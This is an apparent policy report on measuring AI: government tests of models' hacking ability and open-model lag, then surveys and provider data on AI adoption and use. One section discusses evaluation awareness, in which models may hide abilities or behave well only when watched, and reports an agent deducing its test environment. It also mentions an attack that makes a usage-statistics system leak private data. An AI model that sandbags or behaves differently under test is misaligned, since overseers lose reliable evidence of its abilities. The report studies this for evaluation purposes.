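The two ranges cannot show how fast AI hacking improved between April and December, because their results are not on a common scale. The dates are also when the tests were run, which can be later than when a model gained the ability. GPT-6 Astra came out by September, so at least one model with this ability existed at least two months before the public learned of the result. Zero Energy is already saturated, so it can distinguish the two models only by time and cost.

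### When testers get too little out of a model

Official testers have more access than outsiders, but they can still fail to draw out all that a model can do. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it used a prompt that Z.ai had written for mathematics problems. Without that prompt, the model's scores on those problems were 5–10% lower. CAISI also notes that models tend to score lower in its tests on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, than in other evaluators' tests, probably because it uses different instructions, supporting software and token limits.

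AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changed how hard a task agents could solve and how fast the leading models seemed to improve. If newer models make better use of extra computing power, for example, a low limit hides part of their advantage.

Comparing models at a fixed number of tokens can also put cheap models at a disadvantage. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

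### When a model recognises the test

Better prompts and larger budgets do not remove evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave more carefully than it would in real use, or hide an ability on purpose.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues tested whether models could tell tests from real use. They assembled 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to classify them. They measured how often a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 83%, while the human comparison group scored 92%. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

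The study shows that models could often recognise a test when asked to. It does not show how often they do so unprompted, or whether recognising a test changes their behaviour. The models are more than a year old, and their successors are much more capable.

An experiment at AISI in April 2026 came closer to the conditions of an official test. Staff put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on the institute's research platform and took steps to hide where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A single demonstration can't show how often this would happen, but it suggests that removing obvious clues may not be enough to keep an agent from working out where it is.

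Evaluation awareness does less damage to evidence that a model can do something than to evidence that it can't. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown the ability whether or not it knew the network was fake. A failure is harder to interpret, since the model may have held back. Tests of how a model chooses to behave are the most vulnerable, because a model that behaves well only when watched would also behave well in the test. Officials can therefore place more weight on a test that finds a dangerous ability than on one that finds no such ability or finds good behaviour.

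### Testing Chinese open-weight models

American testers can examine a Chinese company's model without its permission if the weights are public. For its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that a faulty set-up was not lowering the results.

Testing a model is harder before its weights are released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) examined a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI before its planned open release. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based its overall cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

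To combine results from several benchmarks, CAISI uses a simpler relative of the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

P(success) = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's capability, δ is the difficulty of the task and σ is the same S-shaped logistic function. CAISI then converts capability to a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 (CAISI, 2026). The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance of success on a task where DeepSeek had a 50% chance.

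CAISI used the score to estimate how far DeepSeek's model lagged behind American ones. It did this by finding the most similar American model, GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. According to DeepSeek's own figures, its model matched American models that were only about two months older.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within six points of GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, a public science test, and matched it on one of the mathematics tests. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Tuning, leaked answers or saturation could each have narrowed the gap on the public tests. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it did not pick them for their results, but outsiders cannot rerun the private ones.

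An analysis on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by roughly eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Other estimates from 2026 also depend on the subject and the model:

| Source and date | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
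| Epoch AI, May | Best open models, overall index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | Leading open models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI calculated its four-month figure from models since January. Epoch AI and the two institutes used different tests, so the October figure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* does not show that the cyber gap widened after July. AISI's own earlier results are comparable with its later ones, and they suggest that the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. The British and American tests of GLM-5.2 also support each other, since both found it similar to Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on separate sets of narrow hacking tasks.

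On the cyber range, however, AISI found that GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. A model can have the individual skills an attack requires and still fail to plan and carry out the whole attack. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks, and it says its set-up probably underestimated the open models slightly.

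An average can also hide an occasional success. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, yet it completed the whole range in one of ten attempts. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The first model to complete the range did so in April, which puts Kimi K3 only about three months behind by this measure.

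If open models follow GPT-6 Astra by the four to seven months that AISI measured, one could beat a network like Zero Energy between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its past measurements do not predict whether open models will reproduce the largest recent jumps. All these estimates count from a model's public release, but developers use their best models internally first, so open models trail the best existing systems by longer than estimated.

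### Governments without a testing institute

Most governments, even in advanced economies, can't run such tests because they lack the technical staff, as the UN panel found. The computing power can be cheap. At the prices AISI estimated, ten cyber-range runs would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It is much harder to find people who can build the tests, contain the models and tell a real failure from a faulty set-up.

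Other governments can reuse some of that work. AISI has released its testing software, Inspect, and parts of the system it uses to run evaluations. Even governments with their own institutes can find these tools useful, as CAISI did when it used Inspect to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. Governments can also work together directly. In May 2026, AISI and Australia's institute agreed to share research findings and collaborate on evaluation methods. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security in June, and an international network of testing bodies met in Seoul in July to work on common practice.

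A small country can learn from results published abroad that a model is dangerously good at hacking, or that a similar open model may soon follow. These results are less useful for questions about its own hospitals, schools or languages, which foreign institutes have little reason to study. They may also omit the confidential details that would explain them. A country that depends on one foreign institute loses its source if that institute stops publishing, as the American centre did.

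In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, Tiedrich (2026) defines the gap as the failure of current evaluations to predict how AI performs in the real world, either because test scores are inflated or because test conditions are too different from real use. Tiedrich argues that closing the gap would help policymakers decide faster, make people more willing to use trustworthy systems and possibly lower costs. The piece is a guest article on the OECD's AI policy site and does not represent the OECD's official position.

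It also points out that countries could use the same mature evaluations whether they make testing voluntary or compulsory. Governments with very different AI laws could therefore share the cost of developing tests. Each government would still need a few people who could judge whether a test's conditions resembled those in which its own hospitals or ministries planned to use the model.

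## Counting the people and firms that use AI

Tests of models show what AI could do for a hospital or a ministry, but not whether anyone there uses it. Governments measure adoption mainly by surveying firms and workers, and the results vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note published by the Federal Reserve, compares three respected American surveys from the end of 2025, which put adoption at 18%, 41% and 78%. All three figures can be right because the surveys measure different things.

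### Building an adoption rate

Surveyors first decide whom to ask. A finance director may know which software the company pays for but not what the staff do with it, while a worker knows little about other departments. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, 10–11% of respondents in late 2025 did not know whether their firm used AI. If 18% of firms say yes and another 10% don't know, the true share could be between 18% and 28%.

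Estimates depend just as much on how a survey defines AI. When the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked executives about seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, it found that 78% of employees worked at firms using at least one. For large language models alone, the figure was 54%. According to Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI*, a survey for the EU found that 42% of small and mid-sized companies used AI or "algorithmic management".

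Survey designers must also choose how much use, and over what period, counts someone as a user. In November 2025, 41% of American workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, but only 35% had done so in the previous week, and 12% daily.

The last decision is how to weight the answers. Suppose that a country has 900 small firms with 10 workers each and 100 large firms with 200 workers each. One in ten small firms uses AI, as does half of the large ones, and half the workers in those firms use it themselves:

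| | Small firms | Large firms | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Workers | 9,000 | 20,000 | 29,000 |
| Firms that use AI | 90 | 50 | 140 (14% of firms) |
| Workers in those firms | 900 | 10,000 | 10,900 (38% of workers) |
| Workers who use AI | 450 | 5,000 | 5,450 (19% of workers) |

A ministry sending guidance to businesses needs the 14% figure, while one planning training for workers needs the 19% figure. The 38% figure is the share of people who work somewhere that uses AI, which is easy to mistake for the share who use AI themselves.

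Real economies show the same pattern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. In Latvia, 62.9% of large firms and 15.3% of small ones use AI, according to *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026), a release from the national statistics office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde. The overall rate is 18.5%, close to the rate for small firms because there are so many of them.

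Weighting can correct for a sample with too many large firms, but not for firms that ignore the survey because they have nothing to say about AI. If firms using AI were twice as likely to respond as other firms, a survey that found 35% adoption would imply a true rate of only 21%. There is no evidence of a bias that large, but response rates are low enough that one is possible. About one in ten firms answers each round of the Census Bureau's survey, and roughly one in four answers its British equivalent.

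### The latest figures

The U.S. Census Bureau runs its Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks. The bureau's most recent summary, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), covers December 2025 to May 2026. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, coordinates a yearly survey that national offices carry out with common questions. The Irish form, the CSO's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026), gives their wording. Eurostat's latest EU-wide figure comes from *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), and the British figures come from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026).

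| Survey | Respondents | Question | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Firms of all sizes | Whether the firm used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks | Dec 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% |
| EU survey of technology use | Firms with 10 or more staff | "Does your enterprise use any of the following AI technologies?" (eight listed) | 2025 | 20% |
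| UK Business Insights and Conditions Survey | Firms with 10 or more staff | Which of a list of AI technologies the firm uses | June 2026 | 35% |
| US Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | Nov 2025 | 41% |
| British Opinions and Lifestyle Survey | Employees and the self-employed | Whether they use AI for work or education | May to June 2026 | 55% |

The EU's 20% is an average of very different countries, with rates in 2025 ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to the Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The average is also already too low, because national statistics offices have begun to report higher rates for 2026. In Germany the rate rose from 26% to 37% in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises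 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points, to 55%, and the Latvian rate rose by 6.3 points.

Britain has several official figures for AI use by firms. The ONS found that 28% of firms with fewer than ten staff used AI in June 2026, so the rate for firms of all sizes must be closer to 28% than to the 35% in the table. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that a separate government survey found 32%, up from 16% a year earlier. That survey used 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). The 28% and 32% figures are fairly close, given the differences in method. The ONS survey also leaves out finance, which is one of the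 industries that use AI most in the United States.

Growth measured within one survey is usually more trustworthy than a comparison between two surveys. If a question consistently misses a third of the firms that use AI, it understates the level of adoption but still gives the correct growth rate. This holds only as long as the question stays the same.

### What happened when the Census Bureau changed its question

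From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". The Bureau intended this to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. In November 2025, it switched to asking about use "in any of its business functions", which also covers marketing, administration and finance. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that the measured share of firms using AI rose from about 10% to 17% as soon as the Bureau changed the question.

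Under the old question, the share of firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, from about 5.7% to 9.6%. An analyst who joined this series to the one based on the new question would conclude that adoption had more than tripled between September 2024 and the end of 2025. The jump between the two series came from the change of question rather than a sudden rise in AI use.

The change also altered comparisons between industries. Allen reports that the reported rate of AI use rose by 10.6 percentage points in professional services and 7.5 in manufacturing. Those figures imply that professional firms were almost five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old question, but less than three times as likely under the new one. A ministry could therefore have decided that manufacturers needed special help partly because of the wording of the Bureau's question.

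*Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (Do, Sood and Johnston, 2026) still uses similar wording, reporting results for AI use in "producing goods and delivering services". Comparing a Canadian rate measured this way with the current American rate would make Canada look further behind than it is.

The St. Louis Fed used European data to estimate how much AI use the old American survey question had missed. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose was on average five times the share using it for production. In early 2025, 7% of American firms reported using AI for production, so the same ratio would mean that about 34% used it for any purpose. When American firms were asked the new question months later, only half that share reported using AI.

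The St. Louis Fed's explanation is that American firms still see one general question with a few examples, while European firms go through a list of eight technologies. A manager who does not think of automatic transcription as AI may recognise it on a list. Census Bureau supplements with more detailed questions found higher adoption, which supports this explanation. But American firms may have read the old question more broadly than European firms read theirs, since a law firm that drafts contracts with AI is using it to produce a service. If so, the old question missed less AI use than the European pattern suggests, and 34% is too high.

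Differences in wording can even reverse countries' rankings. Surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, with 43% of American workers using generative AI in early 2026 compared with about 36% in Britain and fewer in France, Germany and Italy. Surveys of firms had suggested that Europe was ahead. European governments comparing themselves with the United States should give more weight to the worker surveys, which used comparable questions on both continents.

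### Why American estimates differ so much

Allen's three surveys cover nearly the same weeks, so growth in adoption can't explain why their results differ. The Census Bureau's 18% is a share of firms, while the 41% from the Real-Time Population Survey is a share of workers. The 78% from the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty is a share of firms weighted by their number of employees.

Allen thinks the main reason for the gap is that the surveys sample different mixes of small and large firms. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 90% of the Census Bureau's sample but only 38% of the Atlanta Fed's. About 95% of American firms are that small, but they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI.

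Weighting by employment explains less of the difference between the two business surveys than Allen suggests. When the Census Bureau's economists weighted their results this way, the rate rose from 18% to 32%, leaving 46 of the original 60 percentage points unexplained. Weighting also makes little difference in the Atlanta Fed's survey, where the unweighted rate was still 69%.

Most of the remaining gap must come from what the surveys asked and who answered. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven technologies, some much older than chatbots. Allen also suggests that firms answering the Census Bureau may think only substantial use counts, partly because its survey was originally designed that way. The executives who agreed to take part in the Atlanta Fed's survey may also run firms that are keener on technology than others of the same size.

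Allen recommends choosing the survey that fits the question. The Census Bureau's survey is best for the share of businesses that have adopted AI, and the population survey is best for the share of workers who use generative AI. The Atlanta Fed's result is an upper limit on how many people could have access to AI tools through their work. The population survey's figure is also the least affected by disputes over what counts as "use" by a firm, because workers report only on themselves.

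### Use that firms don't know about

Employees sometimes use AI without telling their employers, a practice known as shadow AI. A survey of managers will miss this use, as the UK government's *AI Adoption Research* acknowledged about its own method. The gap between worker and firm surveys is a poor measure of shadow AI, because most of that gap has other causes. In the worked example above, 19% of workers and 14% of firms use AI, even though no workers are hiding their use. The British gap of 55% to 35% is also hard to interpret, because the worker figure includes use for education.

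A better calculation compares the share of workers who use AI with the share who work at firms that report using it. In late 2025 the first share was 41% and the second, from the Census Bureau's employment-weighted results, was 32%. If both surveys defined AI the same way and covered the same workers, at least 9% of workers were using AI at firms that said they did not use it. Replacing the 32% with the Atlanta Fed's 78% lowers that minimum to zero. The amount of unreported use is therefore very uncertain, and both the St. Louis Fed and Allen doubt that it explains much of the difference between surveys.

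Linking workers' answers to those of their own employers would settle much of this. The ONS has built a dataset that links employers and employees, which it says could help investigate how AI affects both.

Firms can also use AI without knowing it because a supplier has built it into other software. For example, an accounting program may use machine learning to read invoices without the bookkeeper knowing. The European questionnaire explicitly excludes AI features embedded in other software from its question about paid cloud services, but not from its main question about AI. Two firms with the same accounting program could therefore give different but defensible answers to the main question.

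Built-in AI usually makes surveys understate adoption. It can also make growth look faster than it is, since adoption appears to rise when a supplier starts advertising a feature that has been there for years. More examples in the questionnaire would help, but surveyors would have to update them often, and each update risks another break in the series.

### Use that firms exaggerate

Some firms may claim to use more AI than they do. Allen notes that when chatbots were new, firms worried about security and may have been reluctant to admit using them. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, and calls for more research.

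Surveys of executives fit this explanation but don't prove it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The executives may be exaggerating, or they may be accurately describing widespread but light use.

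More demanding questions help to separate light use of AI from extensive use. In June 2026 the ONS asked firms for the first time how extensively they used AI. About a third of firms with ten or more staff used it, but only 10% of those users said "extensively", which is about 3.5% of all firms of that size. This is an early figure, and large firms were often unsure of the answer. The other British government survey also covers spending on AI, how often firms use it and what share of staff do so. Such answers are harder to inflate than a simple yes, and officials could check some of them against accounts or AI providers' usage records.

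### An adoption index that measures something else

Governments also want to know how much their own staff use AI. The best-known international comparison is the *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), which the research firm Public First produced for the Center for Data Innovation with sponsorship from Google. Public First surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries and scored each country from 0 to 100. It classed Singapore, Saudi Arabia and India as "advanced adopters" and Germany, France and Japan as "cautious adopters".

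The score combines five indicators:

- Enthusiasm covers how positive staff feel about AI and whether they find it useful.
- Education covers training and confidence in using AI.
- Enablement covers approved tools, technical support and investment.
- Empowerment covers clear rules, leadership and confidence that use is allowed.
- Embedding covers staff views of how far AI is part of everyday systems.

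None of these is the share of staff who use AI. Enablement and embedding come closest, but staff can have approved tools and well-integrated systems without using them. Public First found that where AI was well embedded but enthusiasm was low, 39% of public servants had never used an AI tool. In its launch announcement, ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, says higher scores show more "supportive conditions for AI adoption", which describes the index more accurately than its title does.

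A government could therefore rise in the ranking without anyone using AI more. If the five indicators counted equally, a training campaign that raised the education score by 20 points would raise the total by four. Attitudes are also difficult to compare across countries, because people in some cultures are more inclined to agree with positive statements. The samples average about 330 people per country, so even a simple percentage has a margin of error of around five points.

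Public First asked public servants in the ten countries whether they used AI, and 74% said they did. That figure measures adoption better than the index does, but the index is more useful for working out why staff in one country hold back from using AI, for example because the rules are unclear or nobody has trained them. The index's advice deserves some caution, since it urges governments to adopt cloud services and work with "trusted technology providers", and Google sells both cloud services and AI.

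The survey also provides some of the strongest evidence of hidden use. Among enthusiastic AI users in workplaces with poor access to approved tools, 70% used AI for work without their manager knowing, and 64% used personal logins. These percentages cover only that group, so they are weak evidence about public servants in general. But they suggest that a ministry that provides no AI tools may record low adoption while its staff put official data into private accounts.

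### Access and the falling price of AI

Price is one of the few aspects of access to AI that analysts can track almost continuously. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two years.

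How fast the price of AI falls depends on the score required. The price of getting 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, whereas the average rate of 13-fold a year would have produced a 47-fold fall over 18 months. A government should therefore look up the price for the level of ability it needs instead of applying the average.

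Epoch AI's estimate measures how quickly the price of a fixed level of ability falls. The price of using the newest model can still stay the same or rise, and total bills can rise too, because people give cheaper models longer tasks. The falling price is what matters to a school that needs a competent translator, but it is much less relevant to a laboratory whose rivals use the best available model.

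A 13-fold fall in price also doesn't help people who lack an internet connection, a suitable device or a model that works well in their language, and roughly one in four people worldwide are still offline. In rich countries, most workers can already afford a basic service, so further price cuts may have little effect on how many people use one. Falling prices are good evidence that one barrier is shrinking, but they can't replace a survey of use.

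### Poorer countries

Governments know least about adoption in low-income places, where lower prices matter most. The EU's survey covers 32 countries, all in Europe, and Yotzov and colleagues covered four rich countries. Even in the Western Balkans, close to the EU, Eurostat's 2026 report on AI use has results for only some countries, according to Western Balkans Info Hub's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union*. Public First included India, Brazil and South Africa, but it surveyed only public servants.

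The UN panel estimates that 16.2% of working-age people in the Global South use generative AI. This gives a rough sense of scale, but a particular government can't learn from it whether its own farmers, traders or clinics use the technology.

Copying the European survey would not fill the gap, because it leaves out firms with fewer than ten staff and surveys of this kind draw their samples from lists of registered businesses. Many people in poorer countries work for themselves, for very small firms or without any registration. Suppose that registered firms with at least ten staff employ 20% of a country's workers, and that 30% of those workers use AI. With no data on the other 80%, the national rate could be anywhere from 6% to 86%. Surveying more of these firms would not narrow that range. Adding two or three questions about AI to an existing household survey would narrow it a great deal,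 because households include the people that business registers miss.

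## Measuring how AI is used and what it changes

In a survey of AI adoption, a person who asks a chatbot for one recipe a month and a person who runs a team of AI agents all day each count as one user. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. An adoption survey would record the same result there as in an office where everyone asked a chatbot one question a month. Most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026).

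Agent hours are a poor measure of value. Even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues also looked at output and found that staff wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person. Individual employees also produced more as they took up new AI tools. Some of these gains could have other causes, since strong demand for Anthropic's products would raise sales per representative with or without AI.

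### Turning conversations into statistics

AI providers have detailed records of use, but the conversations contain medical, financial and business secrets. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic produces statistics from them without employees reading them. Suppose that a nurse asks Claude to translate a patient's discharge letter. The system, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, works as follows:

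1. Claude reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, leaving out private details. It might give the topic as "translating a medical document".
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers. The nurse's request joins other medical translations.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The second condition stops one heavy user from forming a group alone.
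4. Claude reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from translation in general to medical translation.

The analyst sees the groups and their sizes but not the conversations themselves. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so computing costs do not prevent providers from publishing such statistics.

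Leaving a small group out of published figures doesn't always keep its size secret. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration, so a reader can work out that the remaining one showed high frustration. Statistics offices face the same problem and often hide a second figure to prevent the subtraction. Anthropic treats such a leak as harmful only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, group or organisation.

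Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from one set of results, and they could not. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of the system that an outsider who plants conversations can sometimes make it leak private information. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against its real traffic, but a government that required these statistics would want stronger guarantees than a provider's judgement.

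The results also contain classification errors. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, the system put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is accurate enough for measuring large categories but less reliable for rare ones. Suppose there are 20 categories, one of which covers 1% of conversations, and the 6% of errors are spread evenly across the wrong categories. The system would correctly place 0.94% of all conversations in the small category and wrongly add about 0.31%, so the category would appear about a quarter larger than it is.

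Badly worded questions can do more damage. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one in each, however trivial, and the statistics will exaggerate how often things go wrong. Anthropic dropped one question from a study by Oxford researchers because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups. Nobody could check by reading the conversations, because the privacy rules forbid it.

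### What the providers' records show

Three providers publish the best-known figures on AI use. Anthropic (2026) released the latest edition of its Economic Index in June. OpenAI's main study is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), and Microsoft estimates the share of people using AI in each country.

| Study | Data | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index | Claude conversations and direct software traffic | Spring 2026 | Personal use is about 35% of conversations on weekdays and almost 50% at weekends |
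| *How People Use ChatGPT* | About 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts | May 2024 to June 2025 | Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% of the total in a year |
| Microsoft's AI diffusion estimates | Anonymised data from devices, scaled up to 147 economies | April to June 2026 | 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI |

Work made up a smaller share of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 than a year earlier, but the number of work messages more than tripled because total use grew almost sixfold. A labour ministry that looked only at the percentages would have wrongly concluded that people were using ChatGPT less for work.

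Earlier editions of the Anthropic Economic Index relied on samples from a single week. The March edition covered February 5 to 12 (Anthropic, 2026), the same week a new model was released. The June edition, which samples conversations continuously, shows that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from that week alone would have greatly overstated how much people normally use AI for tax advice.

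The June edition also classifies what Claude produces. About 93% of chat and Cowork conversations (Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office tasks) led to an identifiable output. The most common were explanations, at 17%, and documents and reports, at 15%. Classifying outputs is more informative than counting messages, which can understate how much people use AI when they delegate whole tasks to it. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but only one instruction in Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

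Counting tokens avoids that problem but can misstate the value of the work, since a short answer about a drug interaction may be worth more than a long spreadsheet. Conversations generally use more tokens when the occupation that normally does the task is better paid. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. But conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

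Anthropic also linked usage records to survey answers from about 9,700 people. Of these, 86% said AI made them faster, and 10% thought they were likely to lose their job within a year. Neither figure applies to workers in general. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also left out people with fewer than five sessions, the users most likely to have found AI unhelpful.

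### From Microsoft's devices to whole countries

Microsoft tries to describe whole populations, which requires more assumptions. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from anonymised records of AI use on devices Microsoft can observe, then adjusts for people who have other devices or only a phone. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) lists further adjustments for internet access and population.

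A simplified example shows why these adjustments matter. Suppose a country has 10 million working-age people. Three million use computers that Microsoft can observe, and 30% of them use AI. Another five million have only phones, and two million are offline. If phone users adopt AI at the same rate as computer users, 24% of the working-age population uses it. If they adopt it at half that rate, the share is 16.5%. Errors from assuming the wrong rate for phone users are probably largest in poor countries, where surveys are scarce and more people rely on phones.

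A rough check against survey data suggests that Microsoft's estimate of AI use in the United States is too low. Microsoft put use at 31.3% of working-age people in early 2026, when 43% of workers in a survey said they used generative AI for their jobs. About 72% of working-age Americans have a job, so those workers alone make up about 31% of the working-age population. Microsoft's figure can be right only if almost nobody else used AI, which is unlikely. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the measure covers selected websites and apps and leaves out AI built into other software, which may explain part of the gap. The measure also assigns a regional average to countries with too little data, and its coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China is weak.

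Microsoft's estimates are more useful for following change. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), the worldwide share rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter and reached 18.8% in the second. In the second-quarter edition, the U.S. share rose to 33.0% while the country stayed in 21st place, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The stall in the title of MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), which covered the same edition, therefore applies only to the country's rank.

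The UN panel's figures for the Global North and South are identical to Microsoft's for the same quarter, so they are not separate evidence.

### Use that the records miss

A provider's usage data covers only its own customers. OpenAI's researchers found that programming made up about 4% of ChatGPT messages, while code and other technical work accounted for about a sixth of Claude's chat and Cowork conversations. The studies use different dates and units, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses each product. Treating Claude's users as typical would therefore overstate programming's share of AI use worldwide.

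Business use is harder to see than personal use. Many companies have their own software send requests to a model through a programming interface. A hospital's record system might send thousands of requests a day through one account, and none of its doctors would appear as a user. Tamkin and colleagues left out all business customers. The June edition of the Economic Index includes requests sent directly to Anthropic, but not those that reach Claude through another company's cloud service. Private use of open-weight models leaves no record with the developer.

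Adding up several providers' figures causes the opposite error. If one product has 600 million users and another has 400 million, the total could be anywhere from 600 million to a billion people, depending on how many use both. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimates that more than a billion people use conversational AI each week, but this possible overlap makes its estimate hard to compare with Microsoft's. Microsoft's 18.8% is also about a billion people, but it includes anyone who used AI during a quarter, so it should be higher than a weekly count. Either Microsoft's figure misses many users or the weekly figure includes some people twice.

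Providers also decide what to publish and when. As of mid-November, Anthropic had last updated its index on June 26. A company may keep figures private because they would help competitors, and it has an interest in results that make its product look useful. Outsiders can't tell which analyses a company ran but didn't release, even if the published numbers are accurate.

### Why studies of young workers disagree

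Layoffs are the most visible way AI can affect employment, but firms can also shrink by not replacing people who leave. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. The sample included only Anthropic's customers, and interviews can't show how much of the reduction was due to AI. But if the pattern is general, young people should feel the effects first, because they are more likely to be looking for a first job.

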